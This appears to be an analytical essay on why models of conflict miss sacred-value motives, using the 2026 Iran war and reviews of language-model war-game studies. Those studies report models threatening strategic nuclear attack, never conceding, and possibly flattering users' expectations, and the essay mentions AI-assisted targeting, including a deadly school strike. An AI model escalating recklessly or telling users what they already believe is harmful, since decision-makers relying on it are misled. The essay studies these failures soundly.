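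No version of the claim identifies the model, the question it was asked or the probability it gave, and no such output appears to have become public. The story does have some basis in fact. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and "simulating battle scenarios". The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) gives a similar account. But a battle simulation may only estimate how many air defenses survive a first strike, without forecasting whether a government will fall. Someone may have run such a forecast in secret, so the claim is unproven rather than false.

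The evidence for AI in targeting is much stronger. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, describes a federal lawsuit in which the government said it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month, according to O'Connor. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted.

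None of this required anyone to predict how Iran would respond, so the system could work as designed while the war failed. It could also fail at its own task, and may have done so on the first day, when an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The strike was a terrible targeting error, but it isn't evidence about whether a model's estimate of Iranian resolve was wrong.

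The Israeli startup AskIt published an AI simulation of the adversary, for which it questioned 122 synthetic Revolutionary Guards commanders in March. Each was built from a real officer's life and career. Crisis and collapse was the most likely outcome of the war according to 38.5 percent of them, while 35.2 percent predicted victory and only 4.1 percent predicted a ceasefire and reconstruction. Yet 91 percent of those that predicted crisis also predicted that Iran would emerge stronger, which the company attributed to the story of Karbala, according to Ynetnews' *60% of IRGC commanders don't believe Iran will win, AI analysis shows*.

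The headline presents the simulation's output as the beliefs of real men, but nobody has polled those men to check. The simulation is still a counterexample to the charge that data-driven models leave out martyrdom, though it also shows that including martyrdom adds little by itself. If collapse counts as a source of strength, the simulation's answers fit almost any outcome and don't help a forecaster judge whether Iran will accept a given set of terms.

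### Four explanations of Iran's resistance

Some analysts agree that Iran was always likely to hold out but disagree about why, and their explanations imply different forecasts for the rest of the war.

One explanation is that Iran's leaders wanted to survive and had no safe way to back down. In March Trump demanded "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER" and a say in choosing Iran's next leader. Iran's leaders could then expect to lose power even if they gave in, so threats gave them little reason to do so. Chatham House describes the result as a "nothing to lose" approach.

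The best evidence for this explanation is the timing of Iran's closure of the strait. In late 2011 President Obama privately warned Khamenei that interference there would bring a severe military response, and Iran backed down. In June 2025 Iran left the strait open even after American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites. It closed the strait only in 2026, when the attackers killed its leader and called for the government to fall. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, told The New York Times that the aim of regime change was "why the Iranians closed the strait". Leverage does not explain the difference, because the strait was just as useful for bargaining in 2025. Neither does a sacred attachment to the nuclear program, which was also under attack in 2025. But killing a supreme leader is also an extreme offense against what his followers hold sacred, and it happened on the same day as the threat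 to the regime, so the timing cannot separate those two motives.

Dispersed command would explain how Iran kept fighting without anyone deciding that it should. According to another article in Just Security, the Guards have 31 provincial commands, each with authority to launch weapons without further orders. The article compares this to a 2002 American war game in which the retired general Paul Van Riper, playing the enemy, let his units act without instructions. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said military units had become "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on orders they had received in advance.

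Only this explanation predicts attacks that the central government would not have chosen. One may have been the strike on Oman, which specialists expected Iran to spare. Araghchi also had a diplomatic reason to say that nobody in Tehran had ordered such attacks. The explanation fits the later months badly, because isolated units could not easily have kept to the April ceasefire, which *The Economist* still described as an uneasy truce in mid-May, or let some ships through the strait while charging others. By then somebody in Tehran was in control, and still refused American terms.

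The leverage explanation is that Iran held out because it could hurt its opponents and expected to get something in return for stopping. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Iran's leaders had spent decades looking for ways to withstand military pressure while increasing the harm to the attacker. Leverage best explains how Iran ran the strait. It kept its own oil moving, collected tolls in yuan and offered to reopen the strait in exchange for concessions. People fighting regardless of material results would have had little reason to protect revenue so carefully.

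A forecaster can test this explanation as the war goes on, because Iran's leverage is shrinking. On 4 December the American military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil, according to CBS News. The strait normally carries that much oil in roughly a hundred days. If leverage were the main reason for Iran's refusal, its demands should be softening. They had not by early December, though Iran may believe that attacks on tankers will restore its position.

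Atran gives the fullest version of the sacred-commitment explanation in *Why the Strong Lose and the Weak Become Strong*. He argues that the Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988 fused the leaders of the Revolutionary Guards with one another and with their cause, and that they experience the present war as a continuation of it. In his view, a small committed core that includes these leaders sets Iran's strategy, helped by its control of the means of coercion. The regime has also described its nuclear program as part of a "sacred jihad".

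Atran has published no measurements of the people who decided whether to fight on. The survey figures in the article come from Gaza. In *How the Weak Prevail* (Quillette, 2026), he also mentions research in Iran, but it was with civilians. If the shared ordeal of the 1980s war binds the commanders, those too young to have fought in it should be more willing to compromise. The opening strikes killed an estimated 40 officials, and any replacement now under about 56 was younger than 18 when that war ended. Yet one American official told the Post in May that the leadership had become "more radical". This counts slightly against Atran's account of where the devotion comes from, unless the replacements are veterans too.

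Only sacred commitment predicts that Iran would reject a deal that kept its leaders safe and well paid but required them to give up what they hold sacred. The closest case is Iran's refusal to abandon uranium enrichment. By the White House's figure, the blockade was costing Iran $500 million a day in May. At that rate, Iran loses $40 billion every 80 days, the sum Dehghani and colleagues offered for the nuclear program in their 2010 survey. But Iran's leaders have never had an offer they could regard as safe. Araghchi said on 6 December that the Americans had "bombed the negotiating table", and Trump has said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. A government that expects another attack may keep enriching uranium for protection alone.

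Statements from Tehran don't settle which explanation is right either. On 7 December Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the blockade would only make the country more determined to defend its "dignity, national sovereignty and very existence", according to ABC News. Dignity fits Atran's explanation, while existence fits the survival explanation. Besides devotion, Atran points to the leverage Iran draws from the world's dependence on oil.

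Survival and leverage are the best-supported explanations so far, because they account for when Iran closed the strait and how it used the closure. Iran's response to an offer from Washington would reveal more about its motives than its response to more strikes. If Iran gave up enrichment in return for sanctions relief and a guarantee that its leaders believed, the survival explanation would be much stronger. If it refused that deal but softened after an apology for killing Khamenei, or after formal recognition of a right to enrich, Atran would have the better case.

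## How statistical, game-theoretic and simulation models lose the motive

If Iran turned down a deal that kept its leaders safe and well paid, the standard theory of bargaining and war would not easily explain why. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so rational governments ought to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

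In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each player, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let cA and cB be what war would cost each side as a fraction of the value of the stake. Both sides prefer peace if

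p − cA < A's share < p + cB

This formula can represent strong attachment to the stake, because Fearon measures costs relative to what each side could gain. Suppose both players value the stake at 2,000 while war still costs each 20. Each relative cost falls from 0.2 to 0.01, and the range of shares for A that both would accept narrows from 30–70 percent to 49–51 percent. Valuing the stake even more would narrow the range further but never close it.

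The bargaining range could close if one side gained from the fighting itself. If war were worth an extra 0.2 to A and cost B 0.1, A would demand at least p + 0.2 and B would concede at most p + 0.1, so no settlement would satisfy both. Fearon rules this out by assuming that both costs are positive, which excludes a community that counts its dead as victories. The assumption is usually reasonable, and even Khomeini eventually found the costs of war too high.

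Devotion can still affect the outcome in Fearon's model through uncertainty. A government knows better than its opponent how willing its people are to endure a long war, and it has reason to exaggerate that willingness to get better terms. Fearon considers this one of the two main reasons rational governments end up fighting. The other is that they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

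The range of peaceful settlements also depends on whether the stake can be split. Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake, such as which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he finds this explanation "empirically implausible". Most disputes have several parts, and governments can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. *Issue Indivisibility*, from the course site Game Theory 101, treats indivisibility as an explanation for war "in theory but not in practice".

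A model loses sacred values when it assumes that money can compensate for giving up the stake. Suppose two governments each value a holy site at 100 and expect 30 from fighting over it. If A takes the site and pays B 40, A is left with 60 and B with 40, so both should accept. Now suppose that the shame of taking money for the site lowers B's payoff by 20. B is left with only 20 and fights, since it expects 30 from fighting. A payment of 55 would still work, because it leaves A with 45 and B with 35. But if B's shame grows as fast as the payment, no payment will persuade B to accept. The peace-deal experiments with settlers and refugees did not test whether shame grows this way.

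Fearon acknowledges that leaders often fail to create such settlements. He writes that alternating kings would have violated too many norms to work in Spain, and that nationalism has made territory harder to trade. He attributes these obstacles to domestic politics rather than to the stakes themselves. That distinction matters for a theory of war, but a forecaster who assumes that a payment is available will be wrong whichever is the cause.

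Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even an indivisible stake leaves room for a deal. Let p be side A's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of the stake's value that fighting would destroy. A expects p × (1 − d) of that value from war, but p from a lottery with the same odds. Side B also does better with the lottery. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war and 0.5 from the lottery. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is commitment, because the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the stake.

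This proof assumes that people care about who ends up with the territory but not about how it happens. A government that loses a holy site in battle has not agreed to give it up, whereas one that enters a lottery has agreed that it might. Baron and Spranca's idea that protected values are rules about actions implies that the difference could matter a great deal. If consenting to the lottery carries a penalty K, the government prefers war when

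p − K < p × (1 − d), or K > p × d

In Powell's case, with the numbers above, any penalty greater than 0.1, a tenth of the site's value, is enough. Game theory can therefore represent the motive with one extra term, and modelers who leave it out are in effect setting it to zero.

Another of Powell's arguments supports the critics. In models where war results only from uncertainty, a government that fully understood its opponent would always prefer to meet the opponent's demands. But during 1939, Britain became more certain about Hitler and less willing to satisfy him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of "accommodating him". Atran grants that Britain and the Soviet Union may have rejected concessions because they could not trust Germany to keep a deal, but he asks why France accepted a deal. Part of the answer may be that France had already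 lost on its own soil, while the Channel still protected Britain.

Political scientists who study holy places think indivisible stakes are more common than Fearon allows. In *Holy places*, a summary of his research, Ron Hassner argues that believers' experience of the sacred makes sacred sites indivisible, unlike other land. His cases include the clashes over Jerusalem's Temple Mount in 2000 and the destruction of the mosque at Ayodhya in India in 1992. He thinks rival groups can share only small folk shrines, where sharing matters least. Yet he also describes successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979, so disputes over indivisible sites can still end in compromise. Sosis (2011), in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, is more optimistic about larger territories, which differ from particular shrines and relics.

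In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard argues instead that territory becomes indivisible through the way politicians justify their claims. They choose arguments that will win support, but some of these arguments leave them unable to recognize any claim by the other side. In her main case, Ulster, this outcome was not inevitable. If she is right, an analyst who fixes the payoffs before negotiations start may miss the motive because it develops during the bargaining. Leaders' speeches would then be useful data, even if the leaders first made their claims for tactical reasons.

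In reply to both Hassner and Goddard, Powell agrees that it is worth asking whether states bargain harder over some issues, but denies that indivisibility explains why states fight. Even so, knowing which issues make a state bargain harder would help considerably in predicting its response to a particular offer.

### Positions, power and salience

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used expected utility to forecast real decisions. In 1981 he made an influential formal argument, as Fearon describes it, that war can be rational when both sides expect more from fighting than from peace. His later forecasting model covers many kinds of political decisions. Experts list every person or group with influence over a decision and give each a position on a numerical scale, a level of power, and a salience, which is how much priority they give the issue. A program then simulates how they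 pressure one another.

A simplified version of the calculation takes the average position, weighted by power times salience. Suppose the scale runs from 0, where Iran gives up no uranium enrichment, to 100, where it gives up all of it. The Revolutionary Guards are at 0, with power 50 and salience 100. A more pragmatic faction is at 60, with power 50 and salience 50. The forecast is

(50 × 100 × 0 + 50 × 50 × 60) / (50 × 100 + 50 × 50) = 20

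With equal salience, the forecast would have been 30. The Guards' higher salience has moved it toward their position, but the model still predicts that Iran will give up a fifth of its enrichment. If the Guards can block a deal and refuse any figure above 0, the correct forecast is 0. The expert cannot record this refusal by raising their salience, because it is already at its maximum. An official with nothing else to work on might also score 100 and still be happy to compromise.

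A later version of the model added a measure of flexibility, which could represent a refusal to trade if the expert recognized that refusal. To represent a backfire effect, the model would need another rule, under which a better offer moves the Guards further from a deal.

Supporters of the model often cite an accuracy of about 90 percent, which comes from the CIA's experience with it in the 1980s. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who worked with the model, reported that it was right about as often as conventional analysis but gave an exactly correct answer about twice as often. That is a real advantage, though the agency's specialists supplied the inputs and deserve some of the credit. The 90 percent figure is also weak evidence of how well the model predicts devoted adversaries, because an analyst can score well on many budget votes and cabinet disputes while missing the few cases in which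 someone would not bargain. Checking whether this happened would require the full list of forecasts, sorted by what was at stake.

### Forecasts built on past violence

Statistical systems for predicting conflict usually forecast where violence will occur and how much, rather than what motivates it. CAST, run by the nonprofit ACLED, forecasts organized political violence up to six months ahead. According to *The Economist*, it relies mainly on some 150 researchers who record riots, government crackdowns, gang warfare and military attacks. ACLED adds indicators such as infant mortality and whether peace talks have taken place. VIEWS, led by Håvard Hegre at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Hegre considers nearby oil or diamonds a risk factor, because successful rebels can expect to profit from them.

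CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. That is impressive, but one month in one state shows little about the system's general accuracy. ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, says CAST works well where good data exist and that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict.

Data on past violence can partly make up for an unmeasured motive. If two communities have fought over a shrine every spring for ten years, a model can forecast trouble next spring without information about the shrine. The method fails when the motive has not yet led to violence. Corrado Scognamillo expressed doubts about predicting new conflicts in a discussion of Iran. He says his United Nations team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once fighting is under way.

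Because new conflicts are rare, a good average score can hide this weakness. Suppose 2 of 100 peaceful countries fall into conflict in a year. A forecaster who gives every country a 2 percent chance will get an excellent Brier score of about 0.02 without giving any useful warning of either conflict.

Forecasters are trying to better understand people's motives. Many search social media for signs of discontent, although disinformation makes these signs less reliable. The Soufan Center, which collects data for conflict forecasting, tries to get undercover access to group chats run by organizations that advocate violence. Members of these chats express feelings they rarely admit in public, which might reveal an insult or a new martyr before the first attack. But a system that predicts only the number of attacks won't show whether an apology or a payment would prevent them.

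Researchers can also record the motive directly. Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, studied 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. They coded how much each territory mattered for intangible reasons, such as sacred sites, a homeland or ties of identity. Claims that scored high were more likely to lead to military disputes and wars, as the theory predicts. The researchers were surprised to find that these claims were also much more likely to produce peaceful agreements. Perhaps governments work harder on disputes they care about, through both fighting and negotiation. A modeler who assumed that a sacred site always makes agreement less likely would have been wrong about these claims.

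### Soldiers who never run

Combat simulations have to include some rule for when soldiers stop fighting, even if the rule is that they never do. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, found that most American military war games and simulations either left out the will to fight or included only minor substitutes for it.

RAND's *Will to Fight* assessed 62 commercial and military games and simulations. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Thoughts on commercial wargames in RAND report Will to Fight* (2018) notes that this was a nonrandom sample from a pool of 75, so the results do not give an exact share for all military simulations. Commercial games generally represented will to fight better. In the computer game *Close Combat*, soldiers feel fear, take cover under fire, sometimes disobey orders and sometimes run away. Hodges, Connable and colleagues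 (*Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model*, 2019) write that nearly all the military simulations, from the 1960s to the present, contained "super soldiers" who did none of this.

To see what difference this made, the RAND team added rules based on the psychological model behind *Close Combat* to IWARS, an army infantry simulation. Each soldier started with traits such as aggressiveness. Being shot at or seeing friends killed produced fear, and the soldier's reaction depended on his traits and experience. The team ran the simulation 7,840 times across several scenarios. The added rules changed the outcome in every comparison, typically by 10 to 60 percent. In one series of battles, at least one soldier in ten fled.

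These runs show that the omission can matter, but not that the revised simulation is more accurate. Letting soldiers flee was almost bound to change who won, and the team did not compare the results with real battles. Hodges and colleagues accept that one set of experiments is not conclusive.

A simulation in which nobody flees treats every soldier as more committed than almost any real one. Critics expect the opposite error, that models will predict surrender too often. When nobody flees, the results depend mainly on numbers and weapons. Suppose 1,000 defenders face 300 attackers. If nobody runs, the defenders have an advantage of more than three to one. If 80 percent of the defenders and 5 percent of the attackers run, 200 defenders face 285 attackers. This resembles what happened in Mosul in 2014. The RAND team later used those events and the battle to retake the city as the setting for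 a tabletop game.

The Dupuy Institute, which studies combat data, describes the Pentagon's quantitative models of the 1991 Gulf War as relatively disappointing compared with one political scientist's accurate forecast. A model that treats soldiers as tireless would not predict the mass surrender of Iraqi troops, though such models could also have failed by underrating American air power. Analysts can make a similar mistake without a computer. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a commentary in War on the Rocks criticized many threat analyses for simply assuming that Russian soldiers had extraordinary will to fight.

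Simulating soldiers more accurately would not show whether a government will accept terms. RAND developed a separate model for that question, which McNerney, Connable and colleagues call exploratory in *National Will to Fight*. It has 15 variables that analysts can adapt to different conflicts. The model gives analysts a structured way to think through a case, but they still have to turn the result into a probability.

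### An average that hides the failure

A model can omit the motive and still look good on paper. Take 100 hypothetical governments under heavy pressure. In 90 cases the stake is ordinary, and the government has an 80 percent chance of conceding. In the other 10 the stake is sacred, and the chance is 5 percent. A statistician who has no variable for sacred stakes will pool the cases and forecast the average for all of them:

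(90 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.725

If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is q × (1 − q) + (f − q)². Even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid the first term. The second term is the penalty for giving the wrong probability.

| Cases | Pooled forecast | True chance | Expected score | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary | 72.5% | 80% | 0.166 | 0.160 |
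| 10 sacred | 72.5% | 5% | 0.503 | 0.048 |
| All 100 | 72.5% | 72.5% on average | 0.199 | 0.149 |

Over all 100 cases, the pooled model is well calibrated, and its score of 0.199 is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. On the sacred cases, its score is twice as bad as that 0.25. These cases are a tenth of the total but account for about 90 percent of the avoidable error. They may also matter most, if governments tend to go to war when pressure fails.

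With 10,000 cases recorded the same way, the statistician would estimate the 72.5 percent figure more precisely but be just as wrong about the sacred cases. The model needs a variable that separates the two groups, and someone has to record it before the outcome is known.

### When the simple model does better

Many of these models work well enough for their purposes without a variable for motive. An aid agency can use a forecast of violence to decide where to store food without knowing what the fighters believe. Hodges and colleagues accept that some simulations have narrow technical purposes for which modeling human behavior would add nothing, such as, presumably, comparing the range of two guns. Fearon deliberately set aside irrational leaders because he wanted to explain how rational states could end up at war. It is a mistake, though, to use such a model to predict how a particular government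 will respond to a threat.

Simple models also have a good record against experts with richer explanations. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock scored thousands of political forecasts by 284 experts. Simple rules that extended past trends generally did better than the experts. Experts who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. A theory that an enemy's culture makes it fight to the death can easily become such an idea.

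Adding more variables also creates a problem. If a statistician fitted all 15 of RAND's variables to Pape's 33 air campaigns, there would be about two campaigns for each variable. The model would probably fit those campaigns closely but predict new ones badly.

An analyst who is fairly good at identifying sacred values can still forecast worse than the pooled model. Suppose an analyst correctly identifies 8 of the 10 sacred cases but also mistakes 9 of the 90 ordinary cases for sacred ones. The analyst then forecasts a 5 percent chance of giving in for the 17 cases labeled sacred and an 80 percent chance for the rest. The expected Brier score is 0.211, worse than the pooled model's 0.199. Most of the error from mislabeling comes from the 9 ordinary governments labeled sacred.

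The labels are still useful if the analyst allows for mistakes. Ordinary cases are so common that more than half of the 17 cases labeled sacred are really ordinary, so about 45 percent of the governments in that group can be expected to concede, compared with about 78 percent of the others. An analyst who forecasts those two figures would score 0.184 and gain almost a third of the improvement that perfect labels would bring.

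## Language models in the role of the adversary

An analyst can tell a language model that the opponent holds Jerusalem sacred and would welcome death in its defense, without having to define a variable for devotion. The American military is already trying out tools that could be used this way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several, including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama adapted for planning and analyzing adversaries, and Thunderforge, a pilot project that uses language models for war games at the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

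Language models write fluently, which makes it hard to judge how well they play an adversary. A model can write a stirring speech about martyrdom for a character and then have that character accept money to compromise. The experiments on sacred values suggest that a better test is to change the offer and see how the character's answer changes.

| Change in the offer | A hard bargainer | A caricature of a fanatic | People with a sacred value, in experiments |
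|---|---|---|---|
| More money | More willing | Refuses | Angrier |
| An apology or recognition | Little change | Refuses | Less hostile |
| A smaller or less likely loss | More willing | Refuses | Sometimes accept |

A model that plays a devoted opponent well should reproduce the last column. None of the war-game studies below tested this, so they provide only indirect evidence.

### The Stanford war game

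*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison between models and experts. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then played the same game, with one model writing the dialogue for a whole team. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o, the newest, for 9.

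The researchers also described all the players on some teams as strict pacifists and all those on others as aggressive sociopaths. Neither description made a significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to argue their way to an agreement. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony".

A model that makes pacifists and sociopaths act alike is unlikely to distinguish a devoted commander from a pragmatic one. But all three models are long out of date, and asking one model to write six characters at once may have blurred the differences between them. The study also didn't test sacred or religious motives, and China's response followed a script rather than coming from a model.

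### Three studies from 2026

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six newer models the briefings and options that graduate students at American universities had used in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students from 25 percent (Grok) to 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent.

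The second-round figures are about what guessing would produce. Each menu had three to six options, so a random choice would match the students' 17 to 33 percent of the time. The design may explain part of the drop in agreement after the first round. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figure. The published prompt also has the model answer both rounds at once, while the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again. The paper doesn't report how often two groups of students in the same role would agree, which would show how much agreement to expect.

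The study did not test devotion either. In a simulation about the Middle East, the models decided only for the United States, Europe and three Gulf states, and the organizers set the moves of Iran, Israel and Yemen in advance. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the models' explanations into 11 categories, none of which covered religion. The category closest to honor was reputation, which included credibility and prestige.

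In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that runs from alerts to strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

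The language models playing these games never surrendered, although critics expect adversary models to predict surrender too often. When the players de-escalated, they chose a milder action rather than complying.

Under the rules, whichever side acted more forcefully gained ground, so the models' refusal to concede is not evidence of devotion. The models also explained their refusals in terms of reputation. Claude, for example, wrote in one game that if it backed down, every rival would see that sustained pressure worked. This is the strategic concern for resolve that Dafoe and his coauthors describe, which a player with nothing sacred to defend can also have.

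Payne's game contains one hint of a nonmaterial motive. Premier Beta, one of the two leaders, has "ideological fervor" and cares about his state's prestige, though his profile doesn't mention religion. Playing Beta, Gemini wrote that it could separate "my public ideological fervor from my private pragmatic calculations". Gemini was following its instructions, since the profile also calls Beta "ultimately calculating", so the remark doesn't show a failure to play a believer.

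A more serious problem for forecasters is that the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the character it played. Each model played both leaders, and Payne found that its tendencies persisted in both roles. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. In the same crisis, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack and ended after 16 turns. An analyst who switched from one company's model to another's would in effect be simulating a different adversary.

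Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that newer models do change their recommendations depending on the country involved. The researchers put different countries into the same written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States.

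These models were advising a state, however, not playing its leader or predicting what he would do, and advice can be a very poor forecast. Asked whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, the models recommended it for Iran in about 5 percent of answers and for South Africa in none, although South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal before dismantling it. The researchers added sentences about threats to national survival, officials' opinions and nuclear options, but none that gave a state a sacred or religious motive.

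The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and on crisis questions a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A single answer from a simulated adversary is therefore of little use. An analyst can ask the question many times and treat the share of runs giving each answer as a rough probability, though a stable share can still be wrong.

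### Why a model might miss the motive

One proposed cause is that models overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues compared models' predictions with a large record of human choices between gambles. They found that the predictions were closer to expected value theory, which multiplies each payoff by its probability, than to what people had chosen. People make a similar mistake when they interpret one another's behavior, so replacing the model with a human analyst would not necessarily remove the error.

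If the same assumption carries over to sacred values, a model will treat them as very high prices and predict that a large enough payment will work. But choosing between gambles is very different from defending a shrine, and the models in that study are from 2024. Payne cites newer research, including his own, suggesting that models can pick up human biases, even emotional ones, from language. Forecasting biases also varied between the models in his games. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next moves by an average of 43 points on a scale that goes up to 1,000, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude was nearly unbiased. Since the opponents were other models, these results are only weak evidence of how well any of them would predict a person.

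Another possible cause is that a few cultures supply a disproportionate share of the training text and of the people who rate models' answers during training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about models' knowledge in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, which collects 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. The three models they compared by region knew fewer of the taboos of West and South Asia than those of English-speaking countries or of Protestant and Catholic Europe.

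The same study complicates this explanation, because several models were more likely to break a taboo when the culture was close to the language of the question. An analyst writing in English may therefore get more careful answers about a distant culture than about a neighboring one, even though the model knows less about the distant culture. None of these studies isolated the influence of the raters.

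The models are also not simply too secular to understand believers. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave religious questionnaires to models that were mostly from 2023 and 2024. They expected secular answers, but most of the models came out as somewhat or highly religious, and only one fell into the most secular group. A survey organization had designed one of the questionnaires to sort Americans into categories such as "Sunday Stalwarts", and some of its questions, such as those about attending services, are ones a model can answer only hypothetically. A model that answers like an American churchgoer may still simulate a Revolutionary Guards commander poorly.

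When a model plays a leader, its most important bias may come from the books it draws on. The models in Payne's study wrote about credibility, escalation ladders and windows of opportunity, much as Cold War strategists did. Payne suggests that their readiness to use small nuclear weapons may come from the strategic literature of that period. If so, a model playing an ayatollah could reason as RAND's nuclear strategists did around 1960.

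A third explanation is that companies train models to be agreeable and cooperative. Solopova and colleagues describe the reasoning of all six of their models as mainly cooperative, but that label is doubtful. The largest category, about a third of the models' explanations, combined deterrence with de-escalation, and those two aims can justify opposite actions. Every model also chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first.

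Payne suspects that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time and typically escalated no further than nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won 75 percent of the time and escalated to threats of strategic attack. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. But if training did produce the restraint, pressure seems to have been able to overcome it. Anthropic also trains its models to be helpful and harmless, yet Claude threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64 percent of its games.

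Cooperative training might instead produce a preference for making deals. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and propose their own. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Such proposals are often sensible advice to a government, but they would be a fault in a simulated opponent if the real opponent considers the deal itself an insult.

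The last proposed cause, sycophancy, has the weakest evidence here. None of these studies varied what the user believed. In the closest test, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a crisis threatened the state's survival and that some decision-makers favored a strategic nuclear strike. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. These increases may not reflect sycophancy, because a threat to survival is a legitimate reason to change one's advice and the opinions belonged to officials in the scenario rather than the user.

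Sycophancy would push a forecast toward what the user already expects. An official who expects Tehran to give in may get a simulation in which it does, while one who thinks its leaders are suicidal may get suicidal leaders, and both will take the result as confirmation of their judgment. The undocumented story about AI predicting Iran's collapse wrongly assumes that sycophancy would push every forecast toward surrender.

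### Caricature

A prompt that stresses devotion can produce the opposite fault, a caricature that exaggerates the traits in the prompt and omits the rest of the person. Premier Beta, for example, is a Communist of humble origins, fond of dramatic gestures, in a game set up to recall the years around 1960. He resembles Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. As Beta, Gemini threatened to destroy the other side's cities and declared, "we either win together or perish together". It reproduced Khrushchev's bravado but not his willingness to retreat. No model playing Beta ever conceded anything, partly because of the game's rules.

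A model built on the same mistake about Iran in 1988 would have shown Khomeini continuing the war. AskIt's synthetic Guards commanders, many of whom saw strength even in collapse, may also have been caricatures.

It is also unclear whether the 31 percent figure for North Korea is a caricature. The scenarios were otherwise identical, so the difference came from what the models associate with the country's name. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling the difference bias, because some states do rely on threats of early nuclear use and the study had no correct answers to compare with.

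Training a model to respect taboos can also make it apply them where they don't belong. He et al. tried to make a small model, Qwen3-8B, more careful by training it on questions with a hidden taboo. Its share of offensive answers fell from 68 to 22 percent, but it began to react to sensitive words regardless of context, and its accuracy on direct questions about taboos fell from 76 to 69 percent. Adding questions about people's values from an international survey reduced this problem. A model trained only on stories of martyrs might likewise portray adversaries as willing to die for a cause when they are not.

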